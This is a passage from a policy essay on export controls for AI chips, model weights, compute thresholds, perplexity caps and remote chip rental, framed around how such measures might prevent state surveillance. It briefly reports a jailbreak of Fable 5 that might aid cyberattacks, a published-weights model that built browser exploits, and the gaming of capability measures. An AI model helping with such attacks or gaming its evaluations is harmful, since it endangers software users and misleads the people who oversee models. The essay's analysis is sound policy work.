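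Tracking would let officials know where a chip is, which performance limits do not, but not what it is used for. If tracking placed a chip in a licensed data centre in Shanghai, officials still would not know whether it was being used for tumour research or warhead design.

### The dispute over the thresholds

Supporters can argue that the limits are easy for sellers to follow. An engineer can calculate TPP in a minute, and the answer does not depend on a foreign customer's honesty. Smuggling is also some evidence that the restricted chips are hard to replace, since smugglers would not take such risks if Chinese buyers could get equally good chips at home. By contrast, a government that wants DPI equipment can find another supplier within months, as Pakistan did.

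Critics answer that the full rules are far more complicated than the arithmetic. BIS received 43 comments on its 2022 rule. One commenter warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up legitimate sales out of caution. Another estimated that the new rules affected tens of millions of components, technologies and other items. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but simplified the calculation anyway. Commenters also asked for more time to prepare, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile what they needed.

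Redesign is a more serious objection, because engineers can design chips to fall just under a published limit. Nvidia did this twice, and each time BIS took about a year or more to respond. The limits still had some effect, since the H20 was much worse at training than the chip it replaced. BIS could deter redesign by keeping the limits vague, but they would then lose the predictability that makes them attractive. A fixed limit also covers a growing number of ordinary products as chips improve. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded the A100's TPP two years after the A100 came out.

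Huang objects to the controls on commercial and strategic grounds. In April 2026 he argued that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The original controls may well have encouraged China to develop its own chips. But when the United States allowed H200 sales, China held back the imports. This suggests looser American limits would no longer be enough to keep China dependent on American chips, though it leaves open whether they would have been enough in 2022.

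## Controls on AI models by training compute, capability and use

Governments have also tried to control the AI models trained on these chips. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others host the model on computers they own or rent, so that customers send it prompts (questions or instructions) over the internet and receive its answers but not its weights.

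### A model compared with a network box

Suppose the interior ministry that had the messaging service blocked now wants to know who organised the protests. An official gives a language model 100,000 public posts and asks for a list of everyone who called for demonstrations, ranked by number of followers. A newspaper could give the same model the same posts and ask what its readers are worried about. The official's prompt has the same function as the rule that the operator's engineer entered into the DPI box. The customer writes the prompt after the sale, so an inspector examining the product beforehand would not find it.

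Customers can also configure a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by connecting it to other tools. The ministry could fine-tune the model to recognise the slang that activists use, much as it could add a custom signature to a DPI box so that the box recognises an application. If the ministry connected the model to the telephone company's subscriber records, the model could look up the addresses for a list of names.

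The comparison is only an analogy, and it fails in important ways after delivery.

| | DPI box | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer adds | Rules and signatures | Prompts, tools and sometimes fine-tuning | Prompts, tools and any fine-tuning |
| What the supplier can see | Little | Prompts and answers, unless it has promised not to look | Nothing |
| How the supplier can stop the use | By ending updates and support | By closing the account | It cannot |

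The provider of a hosted AI model can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas Blue Coat could not switch off its devices in Syria. Published model weights are even harder to recover than those devices, because copying them costs almost nothing. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), developers lose control once they publish the weights.

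Some capabilities may also be dangerous in almost any hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites intelligence assessments that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Surveillance most resembles the DPI problem, because it depends on how a customer uses an ordinary ability to read and sort. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, officials would have reason to restrict it even if they knew little about the customer.

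Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. GLM 5.3 is a Chinese model with published weights. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the model had used public security fixes for the Firefox browser, which had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker could use the same ability to decide which fixes are urgent, but because the weights are public, nobody can restrict it to browser makers.

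### The 2025 control on model weights

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created the first entry for model weights on the US export control list, numbered 4E091. Companies needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much computation would take about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips nearly ten months at 40% of their peak rate. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the limit at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the entry may not have covered any model at first.

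BIS exempted published weights regardless of training compute, so the entry did not cover the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, and an exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries receive weights without a licence.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. They did mean, oddly, that a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in India but not to publish them for the whole world. The exemption for publication was still defensible, because officials cannot contain a file that anyone can copy. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that controls on open models would force developers to check every customer, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. The exemption for less capable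 closed models was also sensible because it let the control narrow automatically as open models improved, although officials would have had to decide which of two models was more capable.

The control would mainly have kept foreigners from obtaining the weights of a few valuable models. It would have done little to stop the ministry from compiling its list of protesters, because a model for sorting posts needs far less than 10^26 operations of training, and a ministry that used a hosted model would never receive the weights.

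Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the rule stayed in the regulations. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. BIS formally removed the weights entry only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. For 18 months, the control list therefore contained a licence requirement that the department had said it would not enforce.

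### Training limits outside export law

Other laws use similar thresholds, but none is an export control. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models on the EU market, wherever their providers are based, but they do not require a French company to get a licence before supplying a model to Egypt.

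A provider whose model is above the European compute limit can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the limit based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users, and can also change the limit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework.

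A rough compute threshold is easier to defend in a law like the EU AI Act than in an export rule. A harmless model that exceeds the EU threshold means some tests and paperwork for its provider, while a foreign hospital may have to do without one that exceeds an export threshold. Developers can also predict whether a model will exceed a threshold, since they can estimate its training compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. But officials cannot tell from that estimate whether a customer will use the finished model to sort patients' records or dissidents' posts.

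### How fast a fixed limit ages

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit on training compute misses more models of that capability over time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined capability scores for many models with data on their training, and estimated that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

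Running a model is also getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of getting answers, so the estimate cannot be applied directly to a limit on training, but it does help to test controls that rely on useful quantities of AI being expensive. The table shows how much of each cost would remain if these rates continued.

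| Years after officials set the limit | Training compute for the same capability | Running cost for the same score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have required about 4 × 10^24 by November 2026, when BIS deleted the entry. That is less than a twentieth of the BIS limit and also below the EU's lower threshold, so a new model could have matched the capability that had worried officials without reaching either.

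Both rates are averages, and progress on particular tasks can be much faster. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

A fixed limit also becomes too broad over time. As chip purchases grow, more companies train models with over 10^26 operations, including models whose abilities have become ordinary. Officials could lower the limit to catch efficient new models, but a lower limit would also cover more harmless ones. Chip controls had the same problem when a gaming card overtook the A100, though models appear to be changing faster.

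Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. They can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. Neither method adds much to the training compute of the model the customer receives, although a rule could also count the compute used for the large model. A regulator therefore has to decide what counts as training as well as where to set the limit.

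### Measuring capability by perplexity

A control could avoid some of these problems by measuring what a model can do instead of what went into it. OpenAI proposed such a measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. He wanted companies to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

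Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next and average the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39, and its perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2.

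Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports that OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code and that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the code is private. Perplexity also depends on the text, so two companies would need to use the same test passages to compare their results.

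The larger problem is that developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3 model. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated them as nearly equal.

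Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would not restrict that stage. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that companies would then have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better ways of training models. Getting more out of reinforcement learning could make matters worse, because it can create alignment problems of its own by teaching a model to pursue the wrong things.

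Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones or struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

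There is some evidence on how much progress a cap would not prevent. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models with published weights and found that, at any given perplexity, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into methods it does not cover, so progress may be faster than this past rate.

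Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as one measure among several, even though companies could store up better training methods while it lasted and then catch up quickly. They think a third party could easily make a shared test and that even a temporary delay would be useful. Their position is reasonable for slowing AI development in general, but as a way to prevent repression, a perplexity limit has the same fault as a training limit, because a model does not need record scores to sort political posts.

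### The order to withhold two Claude models

In June 2026 the American government used a much more direct control and restricted two models by name. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. An Amazon researcher had found it. Anthropic said the same jailbreak affected models that had been on sale for months.

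Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The episode shows how much more control a supplier has over a hosted model than over network equipment in an exchange building. It is also a clear case of overcontrol, because the order put a Canadian hospital under the same requirement as a Russian intelligence agency and ended up cutting off Americans, whom it did not cover.

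Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Commerce had the power to impose these restrictions. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the technology must be released, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives only the answer, not the model's weights. BIS had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had said that merely potential access to technology was not a release.

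Distillation is probably the government's best counter-argument. If a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, some of the original model's ability has left the country even though its weights have not. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This response is strong as a reading of the current law but weaker as an argument about what the law should say, since Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting abilities from its models by systematic questioning.

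The government soon retreated, letting a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June. It removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*). No published limit would have let Anthropic foresee the order. The list entry for model weights was still in the regulations, but it was unenforced and Commerce did not rely on it.

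### Providers as gatekeepers

Reddie sees the order as part of a shift from controlling items, such as weights and chips, to controlling who may use a model and for what. Providers then have to watch their users and judge their intentions, tasks that exporters of network equipment have usually tried to avoid.

Several providers already do some of this under their own rules. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits several kinds of surveillance and also bars customers from using its models to identify content for a government to censor. The European clause on surveillance equipment does not cover this second use. A ministry that asked a model which posts to delete would break Anthropic's rules even if it had no interest in who wrote them.

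Providers also restrict customers by location and ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China. Its rule closely resembles BIS's suspended affiliates rule. A private company can keep such a rule even if a government gives up its own in negotiations, but it can also drop the rule without anyone's approval.

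In February 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to correct code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. According to this material, the tool collected social media posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. That October, OpenAI reported banning other accounts, including one whose user had wanted help with a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China.

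These cases are good evidence that a provider can discover intentions that a seller of DPI equipment would rarely see, because customers typed them into the product. They are weaker evidence that removing accounts prevents surveillance. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the users had already evaded one restriction and could presumably open new accounts. Removing the developers' accounts took away their coding assistant, but the surveillance tool itself appeared to run on published models, including a version of Meta's Llama, which nobody could withdraw. Providers also choose which cases to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases the providers missed.

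A provider may also have promised not to examine its customers' data. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Journalists, rather than Microsoft, had discovered the use. Microsoft investigated and, the next month, cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. It said that it had relied on its own business records and had not examined the customer's data, out of respect for privacy. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first story. As with Sandvine in Pakistan, the surveillance may have continued after the supplier ended its part in it.

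Government customers can also retaliate against a provider that restricts how they use its models. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might help a foreign enemy. A small provider that depended on one ministry for much of its income would find it much harder to refuse.

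Reddie notes that providers have technical knowledge that governments may lack, but also commercial reasons to keep customers. Nobody outside a provider reviews most of its decisions, and a customer who loses an account has fewer ways to appeal than an exporter who is refused a licence. One advantage of providers' rules over export law is that a provider can apply them at any time during the contract, whatever the customer was planning at the time of sale.

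### Renting chips from abroad

American law gained some of that advantage in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control the renting of restricted chips abroad. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Officials decide applications case by case.

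According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the chip controls. About 758 H200 chips would reach that total. Running at 40% of their peak rate, those chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the limit also affects customers much too small to train a leading model from scratch, though they could still fine-tune or run one.

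The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia buys them for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, the owner needs a licence for the change, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them, or risk losing access to future exports. An equivalent rule for DPI equipment would have required the mobile operator to ask permission when the ministry ordered it to block the messaging service.

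BIS calls this an end-use control, but it depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it rents. A Chinese hospital that rents 1,000 H200s comes under the rule, whatever it does with them. The main exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts each user sees and which BIS considers less of a threat to national security. The exception is harder to justify where the concern is repression, because a social media company could use the same kind of system to recommend holiday videos or to hide criticism of the government, and the difference would again be in the settings.

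Data centres must investigate their customers' ownership, including indirect ownership, which is harder than adding up TPP. They must also count linked sites together if those sites share work as a single system, which stops an operator from staying below the limit by dividing 2,000 chips among three connected buildings. But a customer might keep each supplier below the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of several unconnected companies. Slow links between the sites would make it hard to train one large model that way, but would hardly matter for running many copies of a small one.

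Compiling the ministry's list of protesters would take far less computation. If each of the 100,000 posts has about 100 tokens, the model has to process 10 million tokens. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly two operations per weight for each token, for a total of 1.4 × 10^18 operations. A single H200 running at 40% of its peak rate could do that in about an hour.
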